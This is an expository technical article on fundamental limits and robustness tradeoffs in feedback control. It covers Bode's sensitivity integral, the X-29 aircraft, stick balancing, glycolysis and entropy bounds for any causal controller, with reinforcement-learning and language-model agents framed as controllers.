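# Robustness tradeoffs as fundamental limits for reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

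## What it means for a limit to hold for every controller

In a robustness tradeoff, improving a system's performance in one respect worsens it in another. Robustness means how little performance falls when the environment or input differs from what the designer planned for. Control engineers, who build automatic regulators for aircraft, factories and power stations, have long known a strict example called Bode's sensitivity integral. Under it, a regulator that suppresses disturbances better at some frequencies must do worse at others. Stein (2003) compared the designer's job to digging a ditch, where dirt can be moved but not eliminated.

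People make similar claims about artificial intelligence. Training that protects an image classifier against doctored pictures may reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones, and a chatbot that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. Some of these claims describe the systems built so far, while stronger ones hold for any system that anyone could build under certain conditions. Those conditions are easiest to write down in the vocabulary of feedback control.

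### The feedback loop

The plant is the system under control, which the controller has to take as given. The controller, or policy, is any rule that turns the observations so far into an action. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses the example of a person balancing a stick on one palm. The stick and the arm are the plant, the brain is the controller, and the eye supplies the measurements, which take effect about 0.3 seconds late. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, such as a draught or a muscle twitch. *Physical AI* (2026) separates disturbances on the plant from measurement noise and model uncertainty. Measurement noise corrupts the controller's information, and model uncertainty is the gap between the designer's description of the plant and the real mechanism.

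Every controller that anyone can build is causal, meaning that it uses only past and present observations. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, writes this as uₜ = hₜ(y₀, …, yₜ), where the action u at time t is some function h of all the observations y up to that time. Guo places almost no restriction on h and asks what such rules can and cannot do. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, also allow rules that use random numbers. They point out that a controller that learns as it goes is still a causal function of its observations, so a limit for all causal controllers covers it. Many older limits cover fewer controllers because their proofs assume a linear, time-invariant controller, one whose response scales with its input and follows the same rule at all times.

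Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a numerical reward, has the same loop under other names. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write controller, plant and control signal. It assigns anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, so a robot's motors and joints are part of the plant. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, adds that the agent's observations may give only incomplete information about the state of the world. The policy changes with experience during training, but the learning procedure as a whole maps a history of observations and rewards to the next action, so it counts as one causal controller.

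A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, code or a browser and responds to what they return, in a loop. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls, checks the results and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes this as a closed loop, but calls the harness the controller and the model the policy inside it. For a question about limits, it is better to count the model and the harness together as the controller, since a developer can change both. The plant is then the mailbox, the code repository and the websites behind the tools. Disturbances include failed tool calls and web pages where a stranger has planted instructions.

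### Three kinds of claim

In an observed tradeoff, the systems tested so far gain on one score as they lose on another, but someone may still build a system that does better on both. Agent benchmarks give an idea of how far an apparent limit can move. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness, according to leaderboard figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. The top model of the six, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% in a different harness. These are public leaderboard results and not a controlled experiment, but they are enough to show that the apparent ceiling of about 46% was not a limit of the model itself.

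A bound for every controller is an inequality that every controller in a stated class satisfies in a stated class of environments. In an example from Guo's survey, a quantity y evolves by yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁, where u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance of limited size, and f is a function that the designer does not know. A number L measures how steep f can be over long distances. If L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, a single feedback law keeps y within limits for every f in the class. That law learns by finding the past value of y nearest to the present one and assuming that f is about the same at both. If L is at or above that threshold, every feedback law lets y grow without limit for some f in the class. Better learning does not help, because the theorem covers every way of learning from the observations.

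A conserved total is stricter than a bound. It is a sum or an integral that is the same for every controller in the class, so a designer can redistribute it but cannot reduce it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down on one side raises the other. Under a conserved total, even the worst controller can improve in one place only by getting worse in another, whereas a bound often lets a badly designed controller improve on every score at once until it reaches the frontier, the set of best achievable pairs of scores.

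### Who chooses first

In Guo's theorem, one control law works for every f below the threshold. Above it, every law fails for some f, which can depend on the law. The problem is hard because the designer must choose the law before knowing f. A designer who knew f could set u = −f(y) to cancel f, leaving only the small disturbance w, however large L is.

A claim about limits needs to fix the disturbance class (the set of disturbances or environments that the claim covers) before anyone chooses the controller. A critic who can enlarge the class after inspecting the controller can make nearly any controller look hopeless. The limit disappears if the designer can choose the controller after learning the exact environment.

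*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which the controller picks a policy and an adversary who knows that policy then picks the worst environment from a set fixed in advance. A set that is too small leaves out changes the agent will meet after deployment, while one that is too large forces the agent to prepare for unrealistic worst cases, which makes it too cautious to be useful.

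A limit can also depend on what the controller and the adversary can remember. If the adversary must choose one environment and keep it, a controller with memory can probe that environment and adapt. Wang and colleagues find cases where the usual method, which solves the problem one step at a time and yields a memoryless policy, fails for this reason. A limit on memoryless policies may therefore have little bearing on policies that learn.

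### A coin nobody can see

A simple example is guessing whether a coin hidden under a cup shows heads or tails. The guesser may use any rule, including a random one. Let q be the probability of guessing heads under that rule. The guesser has seen nothing that depends on the coin, so q is the same whichever side is up. The guess is wrong with probability 1 − q if the coin shows heads and q if it shows tails, so the two error rates add up to 1 for every rule.

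| Rule | Error rate on heads | Error rate on tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess heads nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guess at random, half and half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follow a glimpse that is right 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In each of the first three rows, the two numbers add up to 1, so the total is conserved and the larger number is at least one half. An adversary who knows the rule before placing the coin can therefore make the guesser wrong at least half the time, and the half-and-half rule limits the errors to exactly half. That limit holds only if the adversary cannot predict the random draw, since an adversary who can predict it can make any rule wrong every time.

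In the last row, the guesser has seen a reflection of the coin that is right four times in five, so the premise that the guesser has seen nothing no longer holds. The sum now depends on the rule. It is 0.4 for a guesser who follows the reflection, 1 for one who ignores it, and 1.6 for one who guesses the opposite. No rule can get below 0.4, and in general this lower bound depends on how differently the evidence behaves in the two cases. Even the best rules still face a tradeoff between the two error rates. A guesser who follows the reflection can eliminate the remaining errors on heads only by always guessing heads, which raises the error rate on tails from 0.2 to 1.

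Feedback over time can have the same effect as a reflection. Suppose the same coin stays under the cup for a hundred guesses, and the guesser hears after each one whether it was right. The first guess is still blind, but its result reveals the answer, so the guesser can get every later guess right. If someone tosses the coin again before every guess, the feedback doesn't help.

The coin example extends to machine learning. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner's success in some learning situations must be offset by equal failure in others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why. A learner that has seen the labels of some inputs cannot tell apart the many labelling rules that agree on those inputs and differ on the rest. With two possible labels and one unseen input, exactly two rules remain,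 as with the coin and the cup. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples, averaged over all possible two-label problems.

Yet learners do generalise. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's law but objected that its sum ignores how probable each problem is. If the coin under the cup shows heads nine times in ten, the rule "always heads" errs only 10% of the time, although its error rates on heads and on tails still sum to 1. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a similar result about searching for a function's best value. All search methods do equally well on average if and only if every function in the set is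 equally likely and the set stays the same under any reshuffling of the functions' values among inputs. They argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition. Goldblum and colleagues used real datasets to test the corresponding premise for learning, that all labellings are equally likely. Labels drawn uniformly at random are almost never compressible, but trained networks compressed the labels of standard image collections more than chance could explain. Schaffer's law is therefore correct but hardly constrains learners in the real world.

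### Five questions for any claimed tradeoff

1. Which controllers does the claim cover? Leong and Doyle derive a floor on how much a stick-balancer's loop amplifies errors of the eye, and they present it as independent of the controller. Their algebra represents the brain by a fixed linear rule, however, so a person who changes tactics halfway through lies outside that proof. Fang and Zhu prove a different floor, on the size of the signal that enters the plant, for any causal controller that keeps the plant stable. It depends only on how unstable the plant is and how unpredictable the disturbance is.

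2. Which environments or disturbances does it cover? As Guo notes, an impossibility result for one class carries over to every larger class that contains it. It need not carry over to a smaller one, which is why the law for learners loses its force once the problems have structure.

3. What quantity is conserved or bounded? Sometimes the total is fixed only for a given budget. An example comes from AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) and concerns kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to known examples. The kernel, which is the measure of similarity, splits any target into basic patterns, and a score records how well the method can learn each one. These scores add up to exactly the number of training examples. The patterns compete for a fixed supply, but more data enlarges the supply.

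4. Can any controller attain the bound? Guo considers a plant that a controller can measure and adjust only once every h seconds, with L again limiting how fast the unknown part can grow. No controller can guarantee stability if L times h exceeds 7.53, and some controller can if the product is below log 4, about 1.39. Between the two figures Guo left the question open. A designer whose product is 3 cannot tell from these results whether to keep trying.

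5. Which premise could a real agent drop? For a related system, one whose unknown part grows at least as fast as the fourth power of y, Guo shows that every controller has some chance of losing control, and that the limit vanishes if there is no noise. No physical agent can get rid of noise altogether. The interval h is another matter: an engineer who buys a faster sensor and a faster processor can bring the product of L and h down from 3 to below 1.39, where a stabilising controller exists.

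## Bode's sensitivity integral and the premises it rests on

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the integral in 1945 in a book on feedback amplifiers. It applies to linear, time-invariant loops and gives an exact equation for them.

### Frequency, poles and the loop

When the input to a stable linear, time-invariant system is a steady sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, and only its size and timing can change. The frequency response records those two changes for every frequency ω, measured in radians per second (1 rad/s is one full cycle about every 6.3 seconds). Engineers can treat a disturbance as a sum of sine waves, some slow, like a change in the wind, and some fast, like vibration, so the frequency response also describes how the system responds to disturbances.

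A transfer function puts the whole frequency response into one formula. Its variable s is a complex number, and setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response at frequency ω. For example, 1/(s + 1) describes a simple lag that leaves very slow waves almost unchanged but cuts a wave at 1 rad/s to 71% of its size and a wave at 100 rad/s to 1%.

The poles of a transfer function are the values of s at which it becomes infinite. Each pole p corresponds to a motion that the system makes by itself, which changes over time as e^(pt). The motion dies away if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive, in which case the system is unstable. In Stein's example, an upright stick with all its mass at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick the pole is at about 3.1 rad/s, so a small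 tilt nearly triples every third of a second. A stick a quarter as long has a pole twice as large, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

The loop L is the plant's transfer function multiplied by the controller's, and it describes how a signal changes in one trip around the feedback loop. If a disturbance d adds to the plant's output y, the feedback subtracts L times y, so y = d − Ly, and therefore y = d/(1 + L). The factor S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity. Without feedback, L is 0 and S is 1, so feedback shrinks disturbances at frequencies where the size of S, written |S|, is below 1 and enlarges them where |S| is above 1.

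The largest value of |S| also measures how much error in the plant model the loop can tolerate. The loop becomes unstable if a modelling error moves L onto −1 at some frequency, because 1 + L is then zero. The distance between L and −1 is 1/|S|, so if |S| has a high peak, a small error could destabilise the system.

### The equation

For any stable closed loop of this kind,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ) − (π/2) lim sL(s) as s → ∞

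The left side integrates the natural logarithm of |S| over all frequencies. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The first term on the right adds up the real parts of the unstable poles of L. These poles usually belong to the plant, although Stein notes that unstable poles in the controller count too. The second term is zero if L falls off faster than 1/s at high frequencies, and many statements of the law assume this and omit the term.

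Without that second term, the right side depends only on the unstable poles. If there are none, the integral is zero, and any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal deterioration at others, measured in logarithms. If the plant is unstable, the integral is positive, so the deterioration outweighs the improvement. The integral is therefore a conserved total, with the same value for every controller of a given plant, provided that the controller adds no unstable poles.

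### Why causality forces the total

Suppose the disturbance is one sharp kick at time zero. A causal loop cannot respond before the kick, so its response r(t) is zero until then, and S(s) is the integral of r(t)e^(−st) over all later times. In a stable loop r(t) dies away, and e^(−st) also dies away when s is in the right half-plane, the region where the real part of s is positive. S(s) is therefore finite throughout that region, and S is analytic there. If the response began before the kick, this argument would fail, because e^(−st) grows without limit as t goes further into the past.

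Under Cauchy's theorem, an analytic function integrates to zero around any closed path. The proof applies the theorem to ln S, on a path that runs along all the real frequencies and returns through a very large semicircle in the right half-plane. The contributions sum to zero, so the integral along the frequencies must cancel those from the semicircle and from any points inside the path where ln S is not analytic.

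The logarithm of S is undefined where S is zero, which happens exactly at the unstable poles, where L is infinite. In *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022) handle each pole by cutting a slit to it from the frequency axis and running the path along both sides. The slit is as long as the real part of the pole, and the imaginary part of the logarithm differs by 2π between the slit's two sides. Each pole therefore contributes 2π times its real part over all frequencies, and π times its real part over the positive ones.

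On the semicircle, L is small and ln S is close to −L. If L falls faster than 1/s, its values shrink faster than the semicircle grows, and the contribution vanishes. If L falls like K/s for some constant K, the two effects balance and leave −πK/2, which is the second term. The argument holds for any controller that keeps the loop linear, time-invariant, causal and stable.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) derives the same equation by direct integration, without Cauchy's theorem. For a stable plant, the total equals π/2 times the difference between the sum of the closed-loop poles and the sum of the open-loop poles. Feedback that makes the system faster overall moves the poles further left and makes the total negative. But if L falls at least as fast as 1/s², the two sums are always equal, so speeding up one motion slows down another.

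### Two loops worked through

Take L = 1/(s(s + 1)), which could describe a motor with some friction under a simple position controller. Then S = s(s + 1)/(s² + s + 1), and at frequency ω

|S|² = ω²(ω² + 1)/(ω⁴ − ω² + 1)

|S| equals 1 when 2ω² = 1, at ω ≈ 0.71 rad/s. The loop attenuates disturbances below that frequency and amplifies those above it, with |S| peaking at about 1.47 near 1.17 rad/s. The areas of ln|S| below and above zero are both about 0.85, as Bode's integral requires for a loop with no unstable poles.

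Now suppose the designer multiplies the controller's gain by four to suppress slow disturbances better. A disturbance at 0.1 rad/s now shrinks to 2.5% of its size instead of 10%, and the range of frequencies where feedback helps doubles. But the peak rises to 2.28, so the worst disturbance is now more than twice as large as it would be without feedback.

For the loop L = 1/s, |S| = ω/√(1 + ω²), which is below 1 at every frequency, so no disturbance grows. The total is −π/2. The law still holds, because L falls only as fast as 1/s and the second term of the equation is −π/2. But the total now depends on the controller. For a loop k/s it is −πk/2, so the designer can keep increasing k and reduce |S| at every frequency at once.

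No physical device behaves like 1/s up to infinite frequency. A motor or amplifier adds at least one more lag. If that lag is a hundredth of a second, the loop becomes 100/(s(s + 100)), which falls like 1/s², and the total returns to zero.

| Loop L | A disturbance at 0.1 rad/s shrinks to | Feedback amplifies above | Peak of the sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(s(s + 1)) | 10% | 0.71 rad/s | 1.47 | 0 |
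| 4/(s(s + 1)) | 2.5% | 1.41 rad/s | 2.28 | 0 |
| 1/s | 10% | never | below 1 everywhere | −π/2 |
| 100/(s(s + 100)) | 10% | 7.1 rad/s | 1.009 | 0 |

In the last row, the law applies in full but has little practical effect, because the amplification is spread so thinly over high frequencies that no disturbance grows by even 1%.

### Why usable bandwidth matters

Some theorists used loops like the one in the last row to argue that Bode's integral is not really restrictive. They reasoned that feedback only has to work over a limited range of frequencies, so the amplification can be spread over the infinite range that remains. Stein answers that keeping the amplification small over a wide range requires the loop to follow a very precise pattern over that whole range. Real hardware stops following its design above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because structures bend,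 computers sample too slowly and actuators lag. Above it, the designer can guarantee only that L is small and falls quickly, so S is close to 1 and all the trading of reduction against amplification must happen below it.

If a plant has a single unstable pole p, and its controller holds |S| constant up to the available bandwidth Ω and at 1 above it, the integral of ln |S| must equal πp, so the constant is e^(πp/Ω). Stein estimates that a person balancing a stick has an available bandwidth of about 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the constant is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick and about 4.5 for a 30-centimetre stick. In Stein's version of this calculation, the constant rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half (46 centimetres).

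The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because an aircraft balanced that way doesn't need its tail to push down. At subsonic speeds the center of lift moves forward and the aircraft becomes much more unstable, with a pole as large as 6 rad/s. Stein calculated that this is like balancing a one-foot stick. He estimated the available bandwidth at about 40 rad/s, limited by the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer.

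To estimate the best possible performance, Stein assumed a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s, stays flat at a peak M up to Ω = 40 rad/s, and equals 1 above that. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes out the algebra. The area under this curve is Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ω − Ω₁) ln M, and setting it equal to πp gives

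M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ω)

For the X-29 this comes to about 1.73, which Stein rounds to 1.75. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop must stay stable even if its signals lag by an extra eighth of a cycle. A realistic version of Stein's curve reached at most 35 degrees. By Grauer's formulas, a peak low enough to guarantee 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had. Several design teams searched for an acceptable controller and found none, and the X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. For later aircraft, Stein advised keeping the available bandwidth at least ten times the unstable pole.

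Grauer, an engineer at NASA, went back to detailed models of the X-29 and confirmed the figure of 40 rad/s but not the reasons given for it. The fuselage began to bend only at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough. The main limit was a lag in the hydraulic actuators at about 20 rad/s. A filter in the control law that advances the timing of the signal then extended the usable range. Grauer compared three versions of one loop. The basic loop had an effective bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and the filters that suppress vibration reduced this to about 16, and adding the timing filter raised it to about 40. In all three cases the integral was 9.5872, or π times the unstable pole of 3.0517.

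In those results, the total stayed the same to every decimal place shown, as the theorem requires, but the available bandwidth depended partly on the controller. Stein had described it as a property of the hardware alone. The formula for M is therefore an estimate, and it can mislead a designer who takes the bandwidth from the hardware list. Grauer applied it to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft with about half the X-29's instability, and the hardware figures gave too optimistic an estimate. Detailed models put the peak higher, although the stability margins, calculated directly, were acceptable. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

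A delay limits bandwidth more firmly than hardware does. In their study of stick balancing, Leong and Doyle analyze T = L/(1 + L), the factor by which measurement error at each frequency carries over into the stick's position. For a delay of τ seconds and an unstable pole p, the peak of |T| is at least e^(τp) for every linear controller. With the eye's delay of 0.3 seconds and the arm and stick masses in their example, this lower bound is about 2.6 for an effective length of one metre and about 6.7 for 25 centimetres. Spreading the amplification over high frequencies does not help, because the integral behind the bound gives rapidly decreasing weight to frequencies above p. Looking at a point lower down the stick raises the bound further.

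### What each premise carries

**Linearity.** S is defined only for a linear loop. A nonlinear loop may amplify a large disturbance by a different factor than a small one, and may turn a sine wave at one frequency into a mix of frequencies. It then has no single curve to integrate, so Bode's theorem does not apply. Other results, such as the lower bound that Fang and Zhu proved for any causal controller, cover some nonlinear and learning controllers by different arguments.

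Dropping the linearity assumption does not always help the designer. Every actuator has a maximum force and a maximum speed, and these limits are nonlinear. Stein points out that no controller with limited force can stabilise an unstable linear plant from every starting state, because a large enough deviation grows faster than the controller can correct it. In simulations of the X-29, the response to small commands overshot by about 100% and then settled, while slightly larger commands drove the control surfaces to their speed limit and sent the aircraft out of control. The Swedish JAS-39 fighter crashed on landing in 1989, and media reports at the time blamed unstable behaviour of its control laws when the control surfaces reached their speed limit. Stein suggests treating a speed limit as a reduction in the bandwidth available for large signals. Bode's tradeoff then still applies and is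 more severe, although only as a rule of thumb.

The integral also assumes **time invariance**. A controller whose settings change over time can turn a disturbance at one frequency into an output at another, so no fixed sensitivity curve describes the system. Practical controllers often change their settings slowly. The X-29 adjusted its gains with speed and altitude, and Grauer applied the integral separately to a fixed model at each flight condition. This works when the settings change much more slowly than the aircraft moves, but the theorem does not cover a controller that learns quickly.

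**Causality.** Without causality, a controller could cancel each disturbance at the moment it arrives, and S could be zero at every frequency. Suppose instead that a controller working in discrete steps measures each disturbance one step late and cancels it then. The remaining error is the current disturbance minus the previous one. A constant disturbance disappears after one step, but one that alternates between +1 and −1 produces errors of +2 and −2, twice as large as with no control. *Effects of Delays, Poles, and Zeros on Time Domain Waterbed Tradeoffs* (2017) describes a general pattern in which a loop that eliminates the lasting effect of a constant disturbance doubles its response to some periodic ones. Delays and unstable poles make the result worse. A controller with preview, such as one in a car whose camera measures a bump before the wheels reach it, can start to compensate early.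 The theorem does not limit such a controller because S no longer describes everything that happens to the disturbance.

**Roll-off.** The total is the same for every controller only because L is assumed to fall faster than 1/s. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², which has amplification at some frequencies but a total of −π/2, so the improvement outweighs the deterioration. How fast L falls matters more than the form of the controller. Ariaei and colleagues get the standard total even for controllers whose transfer functions contain fractional powers of s, as long as the loop still falls faster than 1/s.

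In a digital loop, a delay of at least one step between measuring and acting plays the same role. In their companion paper on discrete time, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) show that the total is then fixed by the plant's unstable poles, just as in continuous time. The law is stricter in discrete time because a digital loop has a highest frequency, half the sampling rate, so the designer has only a finite range over which to spread the amplification. For example, the controller that cancels yesterday's disturbance shrinks disturbances that take more than six steps per cycle and amplifies all faster ones, up to a factor of two for a disturbance that changes sign at every step.

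**A fixed plant.** The theorem limits what a controller can do for a given plant. The total depends on the plant's unstable poles, so an engineer can reduce it by redesigning the plant. A longer stick, for example, is easier to balance. A conventional tail would have made the X-29 stable and reduced its total to zero, but it would also have added weight and drag.

For a plant with several inputs and outputs, Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that the law fixes the total for all the channels together, through the determinant of the sensitivity matrix S. It does not fix how the total divides among the outputs, so a designer may be able to move amplification from an important output to an unimportant one.

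### A controller that seems to escape

Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analyses a controller that appears to avoid the tradeoff. The controller handles disturbances that almost repeat, such as force ripple in an electric motor. It uses time delays to store previous cycles and subtracts its estimate of the disturbance from the next command. Muramatsu reports that it suppresses a wide band around each repeating frequency without amplifying other disturbances.

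The second term of Bode's equation is nonzero for Muramatsu's loop because the loop contains a filter that falls only as fast as 1/s, not because of the delays. Muramatsu derives a total of −πω_bω_cP/4, where P is the period of the disturbance and ω_b and ω_c are two controller settings. Bode's second term gives the same value, since sL(s) tends to ω_bω_cP/2 as s grows and the term is −π/2 times that limit. The same is true of the loop 1/s, whose second term is also nonzero. The delays do make L a kind of function that the older proofs did not cover, and Muramatsu contributes a proof that covers it.

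With well-chosen settings, the controller keeps the phase of L within ±90°, so |1 + L| is at least 1 and |S| never exceeds 1. For one set of parameters, widening the suppression band around each harmonic from 0.1 to 0.25 rad/s changed the sensitivity integral from −51 to −157 without amplifying any frequency in the range the controller handles. Muramatsu also shows that if the filter's cutoff is too low, |S| rises above 1 at some frequencies, even though the integral remains negative.

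The controller inverts a model of the plant, and Muramatsu treats any error in that model as part of the disturbance. If the real machine has a lag that the model leaves out, the real loop gain falls faster than 1/s at high frequencies, and the sensitivity integral returns to zero, provided the loop stays stable. In the digital version, the integral is negative because the loop responds to a measurement within the same time step. If the computer needed one step to calculate its output, the integral would be zero again. The controller may still perform well, because a fast enough machine can spread the amplification over so wide a range of frequencies that it has little effect. But its performance is not evidence that delays or memory let a linear controller avoid Bode's law.

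### Conservation of fragility

Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, applied the law to biology. They argued that organisms, like advanced machines, use layers of feedback that make them robust to the disturbances they usually encounter and fragile to unusual ones. They used the logarithm of the sensitivity as a measure of fragility and interpreted Bode's integral as a "conservation of fragility".

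This restates Bode's theorem for a linear, time-invariant feedback loop that meets the other premises, but it is a conjecture for whole organisms. A proof would have to list the disturbances an organism can meet, define a fragility for each one, and show that the sum is the same for every organism that could exist with the same chemistry. Bode's proof can use sine waves as its list because a linear, time-invariant loop does not mix them. Cells are nonlinear, and evolution changes the plant as well as the controller. An organism could therefore become less fragile in one respect without becoming more fragile in another, if its earlier design was poor or if it acquired better parts.

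Chandra, Buzi and Doyle's *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (2011) avoided most of these problems by first specifying the plant, meaning the system to be controlled. In glycolysis, cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The model tracks only the amounts of ATP and of an intermediate product. An early reaction spends q units of ATP to make the intermediate, and a later one converts it into q + 1 units of ATP. The disturbance is an unpredictable change in how fast the rest of the cell uses ATP. The cell controls the process by slowing the early reaction when ATP is plentiful.

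If ATP runs short and the cell speeds up the early reaction, that reaction first uses up more ATP, and the extra ATP arrives only after the later reaction has caught up. In the linearised model, this wrong-way response appears as a zero in the right half-plane, a positive value of s at which the plant's transfer function equals zero. It lies at z = k/q, where k measures how quickly the later reaction processes the intermediate. The plant also has an unstable pole p, because ATP feeds its own production.

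For a plant with such a zero and one unstable pole, Bode's law takes a weighted form, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover also state:

∫₋∞^∞ ln|S(jω)| · z/(z² + ω²) dω = π ln|(z + p)/(z − p)|

The weight z/(z² + ω²) shrinks at frequencies above z, so spreading the amplification over high frequencies does little to lower its peak, and the result does not need the roll-off premise. Since the weights add up to π, the peak of |S| must be at least |(z + p)/(z − p)|. In a simple case, where q is 1, ATP stimulates the early reaction in direct proportion and the later reaction has no feedback of its own, this lower bound is about 2.4 when k is 1 and about 1.4 when k is 4. To raise k, the cell has to make more of the enzyme for the later reaction, which takes energy and material. This is the tradeoff between robustness and efficiency in the paper's title.

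Glycolysis in laboratory yeast sometimes oscillates steadily, and biologists have long debated whether the oscillations serve a purpose. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle argue that they are a side effect of the tradeoff. A high peak in |S| means the system responds strongly at one frequency, and strengthening the feedback to hold ATP steady raises the peak until the system oscillates by itself. They found the model consistent with initial experiments on yeast.

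The floor on |S| is a theorem about the linearised model, so it covers only small deviations from the steady state. It holds for every linear controller that acts on the early reaction and keeps the system stable. The theorem can explain why the steady state becomes fragile, but it cannot describe the sustained oscillations that follow, because they are large and nonlinear. The paper also claims that similar limits hold for any network that must consume its own product to make more of it. This is plausible because the wrong-way response comes from that consumption, but proving it for another network would require a model of that network, with its own zero and unstable pole.

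## Controllers that learn the system they control

Many newer controllers are neural networks, or programs that change their own rule as data come in, so Bode's integral does not cover them. Two limits still apply because their proofs assume almost nothing about the controller except causality. Learning also reduces performance, and this loss usually shrinks as data accumulate, though very slowly on some plants.

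### A floor for every causal controller

Fang and Zhu consider a discrete-time linear plant, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bv(k), with state x and input v. The controller can use any rule to compute a signal z(k) from all the measurements up to step k. The plant receives this signal plus a random disturbance d(k), so v(k) = z(k) + d(k). The controller must stabilise the plant, which here means keeping the average squared size of the state finite.

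In discrete time, a motion is unstable if its eigenvalue, the factor by which it multiplies at each step, is larger than 1 in size. Let M be the product of the sizes of all the unstable eigenvalues, or 1 if there are none. Let h be the conditional entropy of the disturbance, which measures in bits how uncertain its present value remains for an observer who has seen all the earlier ones. In the long run, the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the plant input satisfies

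RMS(v) ≥ M · 2^h / √(2πe)

If the disturbance is white Gaussian noise, meaning that its values are Gaussian and independent of each other, the fraction equals its standard deviation.

The proof starts from the fact that the measurement at step k depends only on inputs up to step k − 1, so the control signal z(k) depends only on past disturbances, the starting state and any random numbers the controller draws. Given all of these, z(k) is a known number, and adding it to d(k) shifts d(k) without making it less uncertain. The plant input therefore has an entropy of at least h. Among signals with a given RMS, a Gaussian has the largest entropy, so an entropy of h requires an RMS of at least 2^h/√(2πe).

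This argument alone gives a floor without the factor M, which comes from the need to stabilise the plant. Suppose that A is 2 and B is 1. After k steps the state is

x(k) = 2^k · [x(0) + v(0)/2 + v(1)/4 + … + v(k−1)/2^k]

The factor in front doubles at every step, so the state stays moderate only if the bracket roughly halves at every step. The inputs together must therefore match −x(0) to one more binary digit at each step. They carry one bit of information about the starting state per step, in addition to the uncertainty from the disturbance. One extra bit of entropy doubles 2^h, so M is 2.

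One step in Fang and Zhu's proof equates the lowest long-run value of a sequence with that of its running average, but the two can differ. The bound still holds when h is the same at every step, as it is for white noise, because a sequence's highest long-run value is never below that of its running average.

For white noise of standard deviation 1 and an eigenvalue of 2, the plant input has an RMS of at least 2. The simple rule z = −1.5x achieves this minimum. Under this rule the state has a mean square of 4/3, so the control signal contributes 1.5² × 4/3 = 3 to the mean square of the plant input and the disturbance contributes 1, for a total of 4. Fang and Zhu note that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, but the lower bound holds for all of them, so no neural network, however large, can achieve a lower RMS than this rule.

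### How the floor differs from Bode's total

For linear controllers in this example, the discrete-time version of Bode's law fixes the average of ln|S| over all frequencies at ln 2. A gain of 1.5 doubles the disturbance at every frequency, while a gain of 2 leaves the slowest disturbances unchanged and triples the fastest ones. The average logarithm is ln 2 in both cases, but the RMS of the plant input rises from 2 to √5, about 2.24. Unlike the average logarithm, the RMS can be reduced by better tuning, but not below 2, which it reaches when the amplification is the same at every frequency.

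Fang and Zhu cite papers, beginning with Zang and Iglesias in 2003, that extend integrals like Bode's to nonlinear loops and to any causal stabilising controller. For a general controller, the ratio of plant input power to disturbance power at each frequency replaces |S|². If the disturbance is Gaussian and the signals settle into a steady pattern, the entropy argument gives a lower bound on the average logarithm of this ratio. A nonlinear controller's average can therefore be higher than a linear controller's, but not lower.

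The plant's output also has a floor, which depends on the zeros that make a plant respond in the wrong direction at first, as in the model of glycolysis, instead of on the unstable eigenvalues. The example has no such zero, and the RMS of its state can be as low as 1. Only the rule z = −2x achieves this, because any other rule leaves part of the old state to add to the new disturbance. That rule gives an RMS plant input of 2.24, while the rule that minimises the plant input gives an RMS state of about 1.15. No controller reaches both floors, so there is a tradeoff between holding the state steady and keeping the plant input small.

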